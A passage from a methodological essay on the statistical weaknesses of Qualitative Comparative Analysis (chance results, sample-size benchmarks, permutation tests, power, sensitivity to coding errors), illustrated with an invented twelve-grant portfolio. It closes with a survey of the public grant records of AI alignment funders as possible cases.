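We cannot tell from these evaluations how often QCA misses a real cause or reports a false one, because the true causes are not known for certain. For example, nobody knows for certain why illegal activity declined in 27 protected areas. If the GEF evaluators had wrongly concluded that leadership mattered and consultation did not, the GEF would have had no list of true causes to check their conclusion against. Measuring how often QCA makes such errors would require testing it on cases whose causes are already known.

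## How many cases are needed to rule out chance

Evaluators don't need to know the true causes to calculate how often chance alone would give a result as good as theirs. If it often would, the result is weak evidence, however plausible the local staff find it.

The guides to QCA suggest different numbers of cases, but none of these numbers comes from a calculation of chance. Befani's minimum is three cases and Mello's is 12 or 15. Rubinson and Ragin consider 10 to 50 ideal, but accept fewer than ten if the researcher knows each case well.

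Three cases are too few to rule out chance. If one of a foundation's three grants failed, and a formula written before the results were known correctly picked out the failure, a blind guess would have done the same one time in three. In general, the lowest possible probability of a chance match is one divided by the number of ways to distribute the successes among the cases. The six water projects had four successes, which allows 15 arrangements, so even a perfect match would happen by chance 6.7 percent of the time. For the seven countries in the medicines alliance, with one failure, the figure is 14 percent. Researchers usually want it below 5 percent, which no finding from either set could have achieved.

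Chance matters to a foundation that wants to use a QCA formula to choose next year's grants, because the earlier successes may have been luck. Some users of QCA would say that chance is irrelevant to them. Rubinson and Ragin say that the method describes the cases at hand and does not infer from a sample to a population. Befani adds that findings from a complete population are valid for it in the way that descriptive statistics are. A foundation that analyzes all its closed grants has a complete population, so its formula correctly summarizes them, even if some of the successes were luck.

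### How many successes in a row

To calculate how often a random relationship would look perfect, Befani treats each case with a given configuration as the toss of a fair coin. With six cases, the probability of a perfect result is 3.1 percent, so she concludes that perfect consistency is significant with six or more cases. For a consistency of 75 percent, she tries samples of 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 cases. The smallest significant one is 16, because a fair coin gives at least 12 heads in 16 tosses only 3.8 percent of the time.

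The first calculation counts six failures in a row, as well as six successes, as a perfect result, while the second counts only successes. If the first also counted only successes, five cases would be enough.

The success rate makes a bigger difference. A fair coin represents a portfolio in which half the grants succeed. If 80 percent succeed, six grants chosen at random will all be successes 26 percent of the time, and it takes 14 grants to bring that probability below 5 percent. Most of the evaluated aid portfolios had high success rates. In the protected areas, 27 of 30 cases succeeded, so six cases chosen at random would all be successes about half the time.

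Befani also says that if six cases show a perfect relationship, the probability that it is real is about 97 percent. This assumes that real and random relationships were equally likely before anyone looked at the data. If only one in ten of the relationships an evaluator tests is real, the figure falls to 78 percent.

Her calculations also require cases that are independent or drawn at random, and she knows of no QCA that selected its cases at random. Research grants are often not independent either. Three grants to the same laboratory may all succeed for the same reason, which would make them closer to one observation than to three.

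### Contradictions in random data

A longer-running criticism, from the sociologist Stanley Lieberson, concerns the truth table as a whole. He argued that QCA does not rule out that its patterns are random. *The Bootstrapped Robustness Assessment for Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Gibson and Vann, 2018) describes the test he proposed, which runs QCA on the real data and then again after randomly reassigning the values. If both runs return a configuration, the method has trouble distinguishing real patterns from random ones.

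Axel Marx and Adrian Dusa took up the criticism in 2011 by simulating millions of random truth tables for crisp sets. For each number of cases and conditions, they calculated how many tables had at least one contradictory row. If nearly all random tables contain a contradiction, a real table without one is unlikely to be an accident. They recommend designs in which at least 90 percent of random tables have a contradiction. Befani reprints their results, which give these minimums:

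| Conditions | Possible configurations | Minimum number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 7 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 |
| 4 | 16 | 13 |
| 5 | 32 | 18 |
| 6 | 64 | 25 |
| 7 | 128 | 34 |
| 8 | 256 | 49 |

Even 50 cases reach only 70 percent with nine conditions and 43 percent with ten. The minimum number of cases rises with the number of conditions because more conditions spread the cases over more rows, and a row with only one case cannot contain a contradiction.

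The probability also has an exact formula. Let K be the number of rows and n the number of cases, and let C(K,j) be the number of ways to choose j rows out of K. If every row is equally likely and half of all cases succeed, the probability that a random table has no contradictory row is:

`sum over j from 0 to K of (−1)^(K−j) × C(K,j) × 2^j × (j/2K)^n`

For 12 cases and three conditions, K is 8. The term for j = 8 is the easiest to understand. There are 2^8 = 256 ways to assign each row an outcome in advance. Each case then matches its row's outcome half the time, so all 12 match with a probability of 1 in 4,096. Multiplying the two gives 6.25 percent. This figure is too high because it counts some tables more than once, since an empty row fits either outcome. The other terms correct for the repeats:

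`6.25 − 5.04 + 1.39 − 0.16 + 0.01 = 2.45 percent`

So about 98 percent of random tables of this size have a contradiction, which is what Marx and Dusa found by simulation.

Their benchmark is too lenient when success is rare. If only 20 percent of cases succeed, the probability that a random table has no contradictions rises from 2.5 to about 15 percent. Nearly half of these tables contain no successes, so no evaluator would analyze them, but excluding them still leaves a probability of about 9 percent. The benchmark is also too lenient when failure is rare, because the calculation treats the two outcomes alike. Uneven conditions usually make it too strict. If most grants fall into two or three rows, random data produce contradictions more easily, so a table without one is stronger evidence than the benchmark suggests.

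Applying the simulation results to some of the evaluations gives very different figures:

| Evaluation | Cases | Conditions | Random tables with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish R&D subsidies, final model | 34 | 6 | 99% |
| Budget support in Africa | 14 | 4 | 94% |
| Flemish training courses | 50 | 8 | 90% |
| Kenyan journalism fund | 43 | 10 | 35% |
| Processing of water reports | 8 | 7 | 10% |

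The top three meet the benchmark, but two of them look better than they should, because the Polish evaluation merged 13 conditions into six and the Flemish study had only 15 successes among its 50 cases. The figure is only a rough guide for the Kenyan analysis, which used fuzzy sets. The water study looks worse than it should, because five of its eight initiatives had the same scores on six of the seven conditions and so fell into only two rows of the truth table.

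The twelve invented grants also meet the benchmark, which requires ten cases for three conditions. But their table has a contradictory row, as do 98 percent of random tables of that size. The foundation can conclude from the benchmark that it did not use too many conditions, but not that the formula is better than chance.

### An objection to the benchmarks

Mkrtchyan and Thiem argue in a conference abstract, *A Phantom Menace*, that researchers need not worry about random data, and that Marx and Dusa's benchmarks cause the errors they are supposed to prevent.

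Their first argument is that a purely random process could have produced data of exactly the same form as any data from a real causal structure. This is true, so no test of the data alone can prove that a pattern is real. But a fair coin can land heads twenty times in a row, and anyone who saw that would still suspect the coin. A test of chance measures how surprising a result would be if there were no pattern, and the argument does not show that this information is useless.

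The second argument is stronger. An evaluator with too few cases to meet a benchmark will be tempted to drop conditions, and one of them may be a real cause. Suppose the foundation had dropped feedback from its analysis of twelve grants. Grants 4, 5, 8 and 9, all short grants with experienced leads, would then share a row, although two succeeded and two failed. The path `E*M` would disappear, leaving `E*F` as the only formula. If feedback did matter, following the benchmark would have hidden its effect.

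Glaesser (2024), in *Case-to-Condition Ratios in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, recommends adding cases instead of removing conditions. She doubts that a simple rule for the number of cases would help, because the right number depends partly on the purpose and circumstances of the research. She also distinguishes studies in which more cases could exist from those that already include them all. A foundation can be in both situations, since it may have no more closed grants to add today but will have more next year.

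The benchmarks are most useful as a warning about when to distrust a result. With eight conditions and 20 grants, about 70 percent of random tables have no contradiction, so a real table without one does little to rule out chance. But they are a poor reason to drop a condition that the program officers have strong grounds to include.

### Reshuffling the outcomes

*Guarding Against False Positives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (Braumoeller 2015) adapts the permutation test, a standard statistical technique, to QCA. The test uses the actual data instead of a general table of benchmarks. The analyst keeps each case's conditions and shuffles the outcomes among the cases, which breaks any link between conditions and outcomes but keeps the number of successes the same. The analyst recalculates the configuration's consistency after each of thousands of shuffles and counts how often it is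 at least as high as in the real data.

Braumoeller also corrects for the number of tests. Every row of a truth table is in effect a separate hypothesis, and an analyst who tests many of them will find some good results by luck. According to its help page, *fsQCApermTest*, his fuzzy-set test defaults to 10,000 reshuffles and the Holm correction. Holm's method multiplies the smallest probability by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. According to the same page, the number of tests should be the number of lines in the truth table. For crisp sets, the same software uses a simpler binomial test, similar to Befani's coin tosses, according to RDocumentation's *QCAfalsePositive* (2015).

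Braumoeller applied his test to a study of why protest movements succeeded in the Arab Spring. He concluded that even very strong QCA results may plausibly be due to chance.

There are only 495 ways to distribute eight successes among twelve grants, so the probability of a chance match can be calculated exactly, without randomly shuffling the outcomes. The foundation's formula, `E*M + E*F`, covers seven grants, all successes. Of the 792 ways to choose seven grants out of twelve, eight contain only successes. If the officers had written down the formula before they knew the results, the probability of a match this good by chance would be 8/792, or about 1 percent.

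But the formula came from a search of the same twelve grants, so a fair test has to repeat the whole procedure on shuffled outcomes. The procedure finds some formula with a consistency of 1 that covers at least seven of the eight successes in 51 of the 495 possible arrangements, or about 10%. That is about ten times the probability that a formula fixed in advance would do as well.

| What chance has to produce | Probability |
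|---|---|
| Success in all seven grants covered by `E*M + E*F`, named in advance | 8/792 = 1.0% |
| Success in all five grants covered by `E*M` alone, named in advance | 56/792 = 7.1% |
| Any formula with as good a fit that is no longer than `E*M + E*F` | 38/495 = 7.7% |
| Any formula with as good a fit | 51/495 = 10.3% |

The separate paths have even less support. Each covers five grants, and five grants chosen at random would all be successes 7.1 percent of the time. Correcting for six tests, one for each row that contains grants, raises this to 42 percent. The foundation has some evidence that its three conditions are related to success, but very little that feedback and longer funding are separate paths to it.

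These figures also assume that the officers considered only three conditions. If they had tried three unrelated sets of conditions, each with a 10.3 percent chance of fitting this well by luck, the probability that at least one would do so would be 28 percent. Changing the definition of experience after seeing the results would raise that probability further.

The same problem affects Befani's analysis of protected areas. All three failures were among the seven areas that lacked at least one of the four conditions in her final model. The probability of this happening by chance is 35 in 4,060, or 0.9 percent, but that calculation ignores how she chose the conditions. She repeatedly narrowed a list of 28, from which there are 20,475 ways to choose four. A proper permutation test would repeat the narrowing on every set of shuffled outcomes.

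### Running the analysis on random portfolios

Gibson and Vann's bootstrapped assessment is a variant of this approach. They generate 2,000 random datasets with the same number of cases and conditions as the real one, keeping each condition and the outcome as common as in the real data. They then run QCA on every dataset with the researcher's thresholds and report how often QCA returns any formula.

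An initial set of 2.5 million simulations, with 10 to 60 cases and one to six conditions, tested what affects this figure. The success rate, meaning the share of cases with the outcome, had the largest effect. When it was 10 percent, raising the consistency threshold from 0.5 to 1 cut the probability of a false result from about 50 to 20 percent. When it was 90 percent, a stricter threshold did not help. The most effective protection was to require a minimum number of cases per row, and each increase of one in that minimum roughly halved the odds of a false result.

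Each additional case raised the odds of a false result by about 3 percent. This seems to contradict the benchmarks, but Gibson and Vann count any formula as a false result, even one that covers a single case. More cases fill more rows, and each new row is another chance to pass the threshold.

The probability of a false result also depended on the type of solution. With seven conditions, their model put it at 25 percent for the conservative solution and 85 percent for the parsimonious one, though this extrapolates beyond the six conditions they simulated. Analysts who prefer parsimonious solutions therefore have more reason to test them against chance.

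Gibson and Vann demonstrate the assessment on 67 Florida counties, 19 of which had at least one rally by the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, in 2009 and 2010. They used five conditions, a consistency threshold of 0.85 and a minimum of one county per row. QCA found three paths, all perfectly consistent, that together covered nine of the 19 counties with rallies. But QCA also returned a formula for about 94 percent of the random datasets.

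They then raised the minimum to three counties per row and the threshold to 0.9, as a companion tool recommended. One path remained, covering six counties that had not voted Republican and had many college graduates, a large Black population, little unemployment and few evangelicals. Gibson and Vann describe this result as significant at the 1 percent level, but in their table 6.35 percent of random datasets still returned a formula, which does not meet even the usual 5 percent standard.

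Neither figure tests the path itself, because the assessment ignores how well the formula fits the real data. A strong pattern and a weak one get the same score if the portfolios and thresholds are alike. A permutation test of the six counties gives a very different answer. If 19 rallies were scattered at random over 67 counties, the probability of all six having one would be about 3 in 10,000. Multiplying by 32, the number of possible configurations, still leaves it below 1 percent. The path looks real by this test, although neighboring counties are hardly independent.

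For the twelve grants, the fact that QCA returns a formula for success tells us nothing about whether the result is due to chance, because it would return one whichever four grants had failed. The grants occupy six rows, and four failures can fall in at most four of them, so at least two rows will contain only successes.

Gibson and Vann also criticize Braumoeller for shuffling only the outcomes. They prefer to draw each condition independently, so that the number of cases in each configuration varies. For a grant portfolio, Braumoeller's approach makes more sense because it keeps each grant's conditions as they are. If a foundation gives its longest grants to its most experienced researchers, drawing grant length and experience separately will create many combinations that the foundation would never fund.

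### The risk of missing a real pattern

A strict test protects against false patterns but can also reject real ones. A test's power is the probability that it detects a real relationship. Befani's calculation leaves out power because it assumes that a real relationship never has an exception.

Rohlfing (2018), in *Power and False Negatives in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, uses permutations to estimate power. In his simulations, power ranged from 0 to 1, depending on the strength of the relationship and the number of cases. He also examined 63 truth table analyses and found that about half had low power even under the most favorable assumptions. An analysis with low power may leave out a truth table row that belongs in the solution, which would make the resulting formula wrong as well as incomplete.

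Suppose that half of a foundation's grants succeed, but that 90 percent succeed when an experienced lead has regular feedback. With five such grants, all five must succeed for the result to be significant at the 5 percent level, which happens 59 percent of the time. With eight, seven successes are enough, and the power rises to 81 percent. Researchers often aim for at least 80 percent power, so the foundation would need about eight grants with this one combination.

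Correcting for several tests makes this harder. If the truth table has eight rows, the threshold for the strongest row falls from 5 percent to 0.6 percent. All eight grants in that row would then have to succeed, which happens only 43 percent of the time. A foundation with thirty grants spread over eight rows has fewer than four per row on average, so it can expect to miss most real relationships if it tests each row separately. Testing one formula chosen in advance avoids the correction and uses more of the grants.

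The ordinary consistency threshold also discards real patterns. If a truth table row has three grants and a true success rate of 90 percent, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one grant fails, and one failure is enough for the analyst to code a row that small as 0. If the foundation ran the same program again, it could get a different formula by chance.

Rohlfing recommends estimating power before the truth table analysis, when it is still possible to add cases. The R package *qcapower* (CRAN, 2026) estimates how many cases a study needs for a given level of power. The user first has to state how consistent the relationship would be if it were real and if it were not. Few evaluators know these figures, but an honest guess would still show whether ten grants could be enough.

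### Failed analyses that nobody publishes

All these calculations concern a single analysis, but readers of published evaluations may see only the analyses that worked.

Researchers have documented publication bias in quantitative work, where most published findings are positive. In *Publication Bias in Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, Rohlfing and Schwalbach list several causes, including that researchers may adjust an analysis until it gives a result or submit only their positive findings, and that journals may prefer to publish those findings. *An Exploration of the Presence of Positive-Results Bias in Qualitative Comparative Analysis* (2025) examines whether QCA has the same bias, starting from the observation that negative results are valuable but researchers rarely publish them.

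QCA gives analysts many ways to avoid a negative result. An analyst who finds no sufficient configuration can lower the consistency threshold, recalibrate a condition or replace it with another. Doing this until a configuration appears is like trying new variables in a statistical study until one is significant. Guides to the method encourage some of these changes as a dialogue between theory and cases. Such changes can improve an explanation, but readers need to know how many versions the analyst tried before the final one.

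If half of all analyses have little chance of detecting a real relationship, many of them should find nothing. But all eight analyses in the Hivos evaluation, whose Kenyan data had 43 cases and ten conditions, produced at least two paths. This is probably because QCA finds a formula for most small datasets, even when there is no real relationship.

Evaluators working for funders have an additional reason to report positive results. An evaluator who has spent a year collecting data will not want to tell the client that the successful grants have nothing in common. The Itad team that assessed the citizen empowerment projects did say that two of its results were unreliable, and such statements are valuable because they are rare. A funder that has seen ten evaluations with clear recipes for success should ask how many others found none. Without that number, it cannot tell whether ten is more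 than chance would produce.

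## How well the method recovers a known cause

Researchers can test QCA on invented cases whose causes they already know. They choose a causal rule, for example that grants succeed if they have an experienced lead and either regular feedback or a year of funding, and generate cases that follow it. They then remove some kinds of case, since real portfolios have gaps, and add errors, such as recording a few successes as failures. Finally, they run QCA on the altered data and compare the formula it produces with the rule. A computer can repeat this thousands of times to estimate how often QCA gets the rule wrong.

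The formula can differ from the rule by leaving out a path, which makes it incomplete, or by including a path or condition that plays no part in the rule, which makes it wrong. A funder misses an opportunity if the formula is incomplete, and may spend money on something useless if it is wrong.

### One wrong score among twelve grants

In the twelve invented grants, a single recording error can make the method miss part of the true rule. Suppose that the foundation's formula, `E*M + E*F`, is the true rule, that grant 10, the newcomer who succeeded, was just lucky, and that an officer records grant 6 as a failure by mistake. Grant 6 is one of two grants with an experienced lead, a full year of funding and no feedback, so the consistency of their row falls from 1.00 to 0.50 and the analyst codes it 0. Only `E*M*F` and `E*M*f` remain, and they merge into `E*M`.

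The path `E*F` has disappeared, and `E*M` covers five of the seven recorded successes. The foundation would conclude that experienced researchers need a feedback group, regardless of how long their funding lasts. The result also looks more certain than before, because `E*M` has a consistency of 5/5 and the rival parsimonious model, `E*F + M*f`, has disappeared.

The officer could have made the same mistake with any of the twelve grants. This table shows the conservative solution, at a consistency threshold of 0.8, after each possible error.

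| Grant with the wrong outcome | Resulting formula | Compared with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 or 3 | `E*M*f + E*m*F` | wrong |
| 4 or 5 | `E*F` | incomplete |
| 6 or 7 | `E*M` | incomplete |
| 8, 9 or 10 | `E*M + E*F` | unchanged |
| 11 | `E*M + E*F + M*F` | wrong |
| 12 | `E*M + m*F` | wrong |

Nine of the twelve possible errors change the formula, and five of those add something false to it. For example, an error in grant 1 makes the formula imply that an experienced researcher should have either feedback or a year of funding, but not both.

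### Sixteen welfare states

Hug (2013), in *How Inductive Use and Measurement Error Lead to Problematic Inference*, did a similar exercise with real data. He took a published QCA of sixteen rich democracies, treated its result as correct and altered the data. The outcome was a generous welfare state, and the conditions were a strong left party (P), strong unions (U), a corporatist industrial system in which organized labor and employers bargain with the state (C), and a socially and culturally homogeneous population (S). The published formula was `P*U*C + U*C*S`.

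Hug first dropped one country at a time. The formula, which has two paths, changed only when he dropped Ireland or Belgium. Each was the only country that its path covered and the other path did not. When he dropped two countries at a time, the formula changed for 29 of the 120 possible pairs.

He then reversed the outcome of one country at a time, and the formula changed in four of sixteen runs. An error about Ireland or Belgium removed a path, and an error about Japan or New Zealand added a false one. Each of these four countries was the only case in its truth table row, so no other case could offset the error.

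Hug writes that just under 40 percent of pairs of errors leave the formula unchanged, but his table gives 17.5 percent. He seems to have taken the largest figure in the table, 37.5 percent, which belongs to a different formula. That formula comes from the 45 pairs that include at least one of the five countries with all four conditions and none of the four countries that are alone in their rows. An error about one of those five countries left the original formula unchanged when it was the only error, so Hug seems to have required perfect consistency for pairs of errors but not for single ones. If he had required it for both, only seven of the sixteen single errors would have left the formula unchanged.

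Thiem, Spöhel and Dusa, in *Enhancing Sensitivity Diagnostics for Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, found that Hug's data contained two miscoded outcomes, for Germany and the Netherlands. They also pointed out that two formulas can differ without contradicting each other, which Hug and other testers had not taken into account. A formula that keeps `P*U*C` and loses `U*C*S` is incomplete but not wrong. By this standard, only two of Hug's sixteen single errors, those involving Japan and New Zealand, produced a false claim.

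One or two errors in sixteen cases is realistic. Hug cites a study in which about 10 percent of survey respondents gave wrong answers about whether they had changed jobs. In earlier work on studies of civil war and social protest, he estimated that up to 20 percent of yes-or-no outcomes were wrong. It is hardly easier to establish whether other researchers relied on a result than whether someone changed jobs.

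### Thresholds, calibration and random conditions

An analyst can also change the result without making any mistake. In *Fuzzy Sets on Shaky Ground*, Krogslund, Choi and Poertner replicated three published fuzzy-set studies and varied the original authors' choices. The studies explained welfare spending in South Korea, rapid trade reform under Latin American governments, and European Union states' support for a common foreign policy.

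The Korean model had three conditions: a large elderly population, high unemployment and high income per person. It produced nine different formulas across all possible consistency thresholds and minimum numbers of cases per row, though some of those thresholds were too low for any careful analyst to use. The Latin American study gives a more realistic example. When Krogslund and colleagues raised its threshold from 0.75 to 0.77, the formula added weak economic growth as a requirement. When they also lowered the minimum number of cases per row from two to one, the formula gained three more combinations. An analyst could not use knowledge of Latin American trade policy to decide whether 0.75 or 0.77 is correct.

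They also moved the crossover point, and shifts of up to 2.5 percent in either direction more than doubled the number of formulas that the Korean data could produce. The Latin American results changed little at consistency thresholds above 0.5, even with shifts of 5 percent. In the European study, where they altered all the fuzzy scores, the results were stable up to 1 percent and began to change at 2.5 percent. The effect of calibration therefore depends on the data, and a funder can only learn how much it matters in its own portfolio by trying other anchors.

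In their last test, Krogslund and colleagues added a condition made of random numbers to each study. It appeared in at least one sufficient combination in 75.2 percent of the Korean results, 99 percent of the Latin American ones and all of the European ones. They call this confirmation bias. Limited diversity is a likely reason, because many rows have no neighboring row to merge with. With the random condition, the European model had 32 rows for 15 states, and the Latin American one had 256 rows for 61 cases.

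The same thing would happen to the foundation. Suppose an officer tosses a coin for each of the twelve grants and adds the result as a fourth condition. The coin drops out of the conservative formula only if both heads and tails occur in each of the three successful rows and the two grants in the contradictory row get the same result. The probability of this is 3/4 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or 3 in 32, so the coin toss would appear in the formula 91 percent of the time.

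Some conditions in a QCA formula may still matter, but a condition's presence there is weak evidence that it does, at least when the cases are few and the formula is conservative. Krogslund and colleagues do not advise abandoning the method, but they recommend that researchers show the results for many parameter values before using knowledge of the cases to justify a particular choice.

### Small samples have gaps and large ones have errors

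Arel-Bundock (2022), in *The Double Bind of Qualitative Comparative Analysis*, tested whether more cases would solve these problems, using crisp-set data simulated from a rule with four conditions. He generated hundreds of thousands of datasets with 20 to 300 cases and up to three "bad" observations that broke the rule. In some simulations every configuration was equally likely, and in others some were much more common, as in most real data.

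He measured wrongness as the share of a solution's causal claims that were false, and completeness as the share of the rule's true claims that the solution included. If QCA returned several equally good formulas (one of his datasets produced 72), he counted only the one that scored best. This is generous to QCA, because an evaluator would not know which one that was.

| Cases | Bad observations | Consistency threshold | False claims |
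|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 1.00 | about 38% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.00 | over 70% |
| 20 | 1 | 0.75 | about 30% |
| 20 | 3 | 0.75 | about 60% |
| 50 | 1 | 0.75 | about 20% |

With a threshold of 1, a single exception disqualifies a row however many cases agree, so adding good cases does not help. A threshold of 0.75 allows some exceptions, but only in rows with at least four cases. A small portfolio spread over eight rows has few rows that large.

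Gaps in the data make solutions incomplete. QCA needed more than 70 cases to recover the whole rule when all configurations were equally likely, and typically over 300 when some were more common than others. Half of the 199 QCA articles that Arel-Bundock collected had fewer than 63 cases, and a quarter had fewer than 25.

The foundation's three-condition rule is simpler, so recovering it takes fewer grants. The parsimonious solution will be `E*M + E*F` alone only if the portfolio contains these five of the eight possible kinds of grant: `E*M*f`, `E*m*F`, `E*m*f`, `e*M*f` and `e*m*F`. If all eight kinds were equally common and nobody made errors, a portfolio of twelve grants would contain all five 28 percent of the time, and a portfolio of thirty 91 percent of the time. But funders do not spread their grants evenly. If only one grant in fifty goes to a newcomer with feedback and short funding,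 a portfolio of thirty will have no such grant 55 percent of the time, and without one the rival formula `E*F + M*f` remains possible.

Small datasets leave out configurations, while large ones are harder to keep free of errors. Arel-Bundock calls this a double bind. A foundation can reread every file for thirty grants, but for three hundred it would probably rely on a database or on quick judgments by several people.

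### The dispute over solution types

Researchers also use simulations to try to settle the dispute over which solution to interpret. Baumgartner favors the parsimonious solution, but Adrian Dusa, who wrote the R package for QCA, argued in 2019 that the intermediate solution is best at finding combinations of conditions that guarantee the outcome. His test used one causal rule and data without errors.

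Baumgartner (2021), in *Qualitative Comparative Analysis and robust sufficiency*, objects that no short list of conditions can guarantee an outcome in the real world. In his example, a working power plant with an intact power line supplies a city, unless the staff go on strike. He therefore calls a combination of conditions robustly sufficient if it always produces the outcome when nothing outside the analysis interferes.

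A robustly sufficient combination may still include conditions that do not matter. The city has power whenever the hydroelectric plant works, its line is intact and the nuclear plant is closed, but closing the nuclear plant does not help. Likewise, if the foundation's rule is true, every grant with an experienced lead, feedback and short funding succeeds, but the short funding does not help. Baumgartner calls a robustly sufficient combination minimal if no part of it would be enough by itself.

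To see which solution type finds these combinations, he drew 1,000 random rules with up to five relevant conditions and generated 15,000 datasets of 26 to 130 cases. He removed 6, 28 or 50 percent of the possible configurations. In the crisp-set data, he left the remaining cases intact or replaced 5 or 15 percent of them with cases that broke the rule. In the fuzzy-set data, he blurred the scores slightly or heavily. He also included the unminimized truth table rows coded 1 in the comparison.

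| Solution | Robustly sufficient paths, all crisp-set data | Minimal paths, crisp-set data without errors |
|---|---|---|
| Truth table rows | 88% | 0% |
| Conservative | 83% | 28% |
| Intermediate, expectations that match the rule | between 63% and 83% | 60% |
| Intermediate, every condition expected to help | between 63% and 83% | 58% |
| Parsimonious | 63% | 75% |

The intermediate solution does not rank first on either measure, even when its directional expectations are exactly right, which no evaluator can be sure of. The conservative solution is better at finding combinations that work, and the parsimonious solution is better at finding which conditions are needed. But the parsimonious solution's advantage depends on clean data. In crisp-set data with errors, only 20 percent of its paths were minimal, though that was still the best score of any solution. In heavily blurred fuzzy-set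 data, the figure was 8 percent.

Baumgartner has a stake in the dispute, since he developed a method that produces only parsimonious models, but he tested many more rules than Dusa did and included errors. His simulation spreads those errors at random, whereas a program officer may give the benefit of the doubt to researchers with good reputations. It also does not count analyses that returned no formula. Because it always includes a real rule, it cannot show what each solution does when the conditions are irrelevant. Gibson and Vann's results on random data suggested that the parsimonious solution is the most likely to return a formula in that case.

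A foundation that plans to repeat a kind of grant that worked can use the conservative solution and accept that some of the conditions may be unnecessary. To learn whether it can stop paying for one of them, it needs the parsimonious solution and very accurate data. The twelve grants lack two of the eight configurations, or 25 percent, and one wrong score would be an error rate of 8 percent. In Baumgartner's simulations, data with gaps and errors in this range seldom revealed which conditions were unnecessary, and his smallest datasets had more than twice as many cases.

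### Can knowledge of the cases make up for this?

A defender of QCA can object that these tests leave out half of the method. A computer generates the simulated cases, so nobody can visit them, interview the people involved or notice that a score looks odd. Evaluators can do all of this, as the case study of the Ugandan water initiative showed. Krogslund and colleagues concede that a sufficiently expert user might choose accurate calibration values and include only conditions that matter. Arel-Bundock believes his results make qualitative work more important, because it can guard against errors in the data.

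Rohlfing, who also studied the power of QCA, replies that evaluators already run simulations. In any empirical study, researchers should check whether the solution depends on debatable decisions, such as the consistency threshold, by changing the decision and rerunning the analysis. Because a simulation uses the same procedure, someone who accepts robustness checks cannot reject simulations in principle.

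Case knowledge could still help despite his reply, but only with errors that evaluators notice. People tend to check the cases that don't fit. Hug describes a study of trade union membership in which Italy contradicted the explanation. The researchers suspected a measurement error for Italy but not for any other country. In the foundation's portfolio, recording grant 6 as a failure would create a contradiction with grant 7, so the officers would probably look at both files again. An error in grant 12 would create no contradiction, because it is alone in its row. An error in grant 11 would remove the only contradiction in the table and make the data look better. The errors in grants 11 and 12 would each put a false path into the formula, and the officers would catch them only if they checked every grant, including those that fit.

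A table of all the single errors, like the one for the twelve grants, shows evaluators which grants to check first. Making it takes one more run of the analysis per case. If the conclusion depends on the outcome of a particular grant, a second person can review that grant's file before the foundation acts on the formula.

### Coincidence analysis and combinational regularity analysis

Two newer methods look for the same kind of causal rule as QCA but use different procedures. One is Baumgartner's coincidence analysis (CNA). Whereas QCA starts with complete configurations and removes conditions, CNA starts with single conditions, tests whether each is sufficient for the outcome across the whole dataset, and adds a second condition only where one is not enough. It then looks for the shortest set of alternatives that accounts for the successes. Because it does not merge truth table rows, it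 needs no assumptions about logical remainders.

When perfect consistency is required, this procedure gives the same two answers for the twelve grants as the parsimonious solution. No single condition is sufficient, but three pairs are (`E*M`, `E*F` and `M*f`). The shortest formulas that cover seven of the eight successes are `E*F + E*M` and `E*F + M*f`. CNA does not resolve the ambiguity, because the foundation never made the grant that could.

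The two methods give different answers at a consistency threshold of 0.8. Six of the seven grants with regular feedback succeeded, for a consistency of 0.86, so CNA accepts feedback as sufficient by itself. Its formula, `M + E*F`, covers all eight successes and one failure, grant 11. In QCA, grant 11 shares a truth-table row only with grant 10, the other newcomer with feedback and a full year. That row's consistency is 0.5, below the threshold, so QCA keeps experience as a requirement.

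Either method could be right. If grant 10 was lucky, newcomers need more than feedback, and CNA missed this because the five experienced researchers with feedback outweighed one failure. If grant 11 was unlucky or an officer scored it incorrectly, QCA wrongly excluded newcomers from the recipe because of one bad result. To find out, the foundation would have to read the two files and perhaps fund a few more newcomers.

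Combinational regularity analysis (CORA), which Thiem and colleagues developed, extends the switching-circuit logic that QCA already uses. Just as a circuit can have several outputs, CORA can analyze several outcomes together. A foundation could use it to ask which conditions lead both to findings that others use and to a newcomer who goes on to lead a second project. This helps a funder with more than one goal, but each additional outcome is another score that someone can get wrong, and there are still only twelve grants to analyze.

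## What a funder's alignment grants would offer as cases

Real grants would be harder to score than the twelve invented ones, and a funder would first have to decide which grants to include. AI alignment research aims to make powerful AI systems reliably act as people intend and avoid harmful behavior. The Alignment Project, a fund for such research run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes its goal in similar words. The institute's *Our priority research areas* requires a project to try either to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they attempt, or to design systems that do not attempt them. Most funders in this area also pay for courses, conferences, policy work and journalism, so an evaluator would have to pick out the research grants by hand.

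### What the funders publish

The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) made small grants, many of them to individuals, from 2017 until it closed in August 2026. It made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, according to EA Funds, which ran it. The public ones are in EA Funds' *Grants Database*, which lists 1,591 grants from all its funds between 2017 and 2025. Users can filter the grants by fund, date, grantee and size, and download the list.

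Many LTFF grants also have a written explanation. For example, EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) explains a round of 21 grants worth $875,150. Such reports are useful for QCA because they record what the managers knew when they made the grants, before the outcomes could influence how anyone scored the conditions.

The written record has gaps, however. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues announced in *July 2021* that public reports had become optional for grantees. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues later reported on 327 grants from a period ending in April 2023, in which 52 grantees had asked for no public report. Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024) counted 13 more such requests over the next eleven months in *Long-Term Future Fund March 2024 payout recommendations*, as well as 25 grantees who wanted to be anonymous. The hidden grants may differ from the others, since people doing sensitive work have more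 reason to ask for privacy. The funder could include them in its own analysis, but an outside evaluator could not.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) organizes grant decisions for donors, chiefly Jaan Tallinn. Its website lists nearly 600 grants since 2019, with the round, the source of the money, the organization, the amount, the charity that received it and the purpose. The purpose is usually "general support", and there is no column for results. The list also includes longevity research, charter cities and a cave exploration society. According to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), 86 percent of the money recommended in 2025 went to AI, but the AI organizations on the list include campaigners and a center for journalists as well as research groups.

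Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, publishes grants by fund on its website. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* bases its figures on the public grants of two of these funds and treats the total of non-public grants as unknown.

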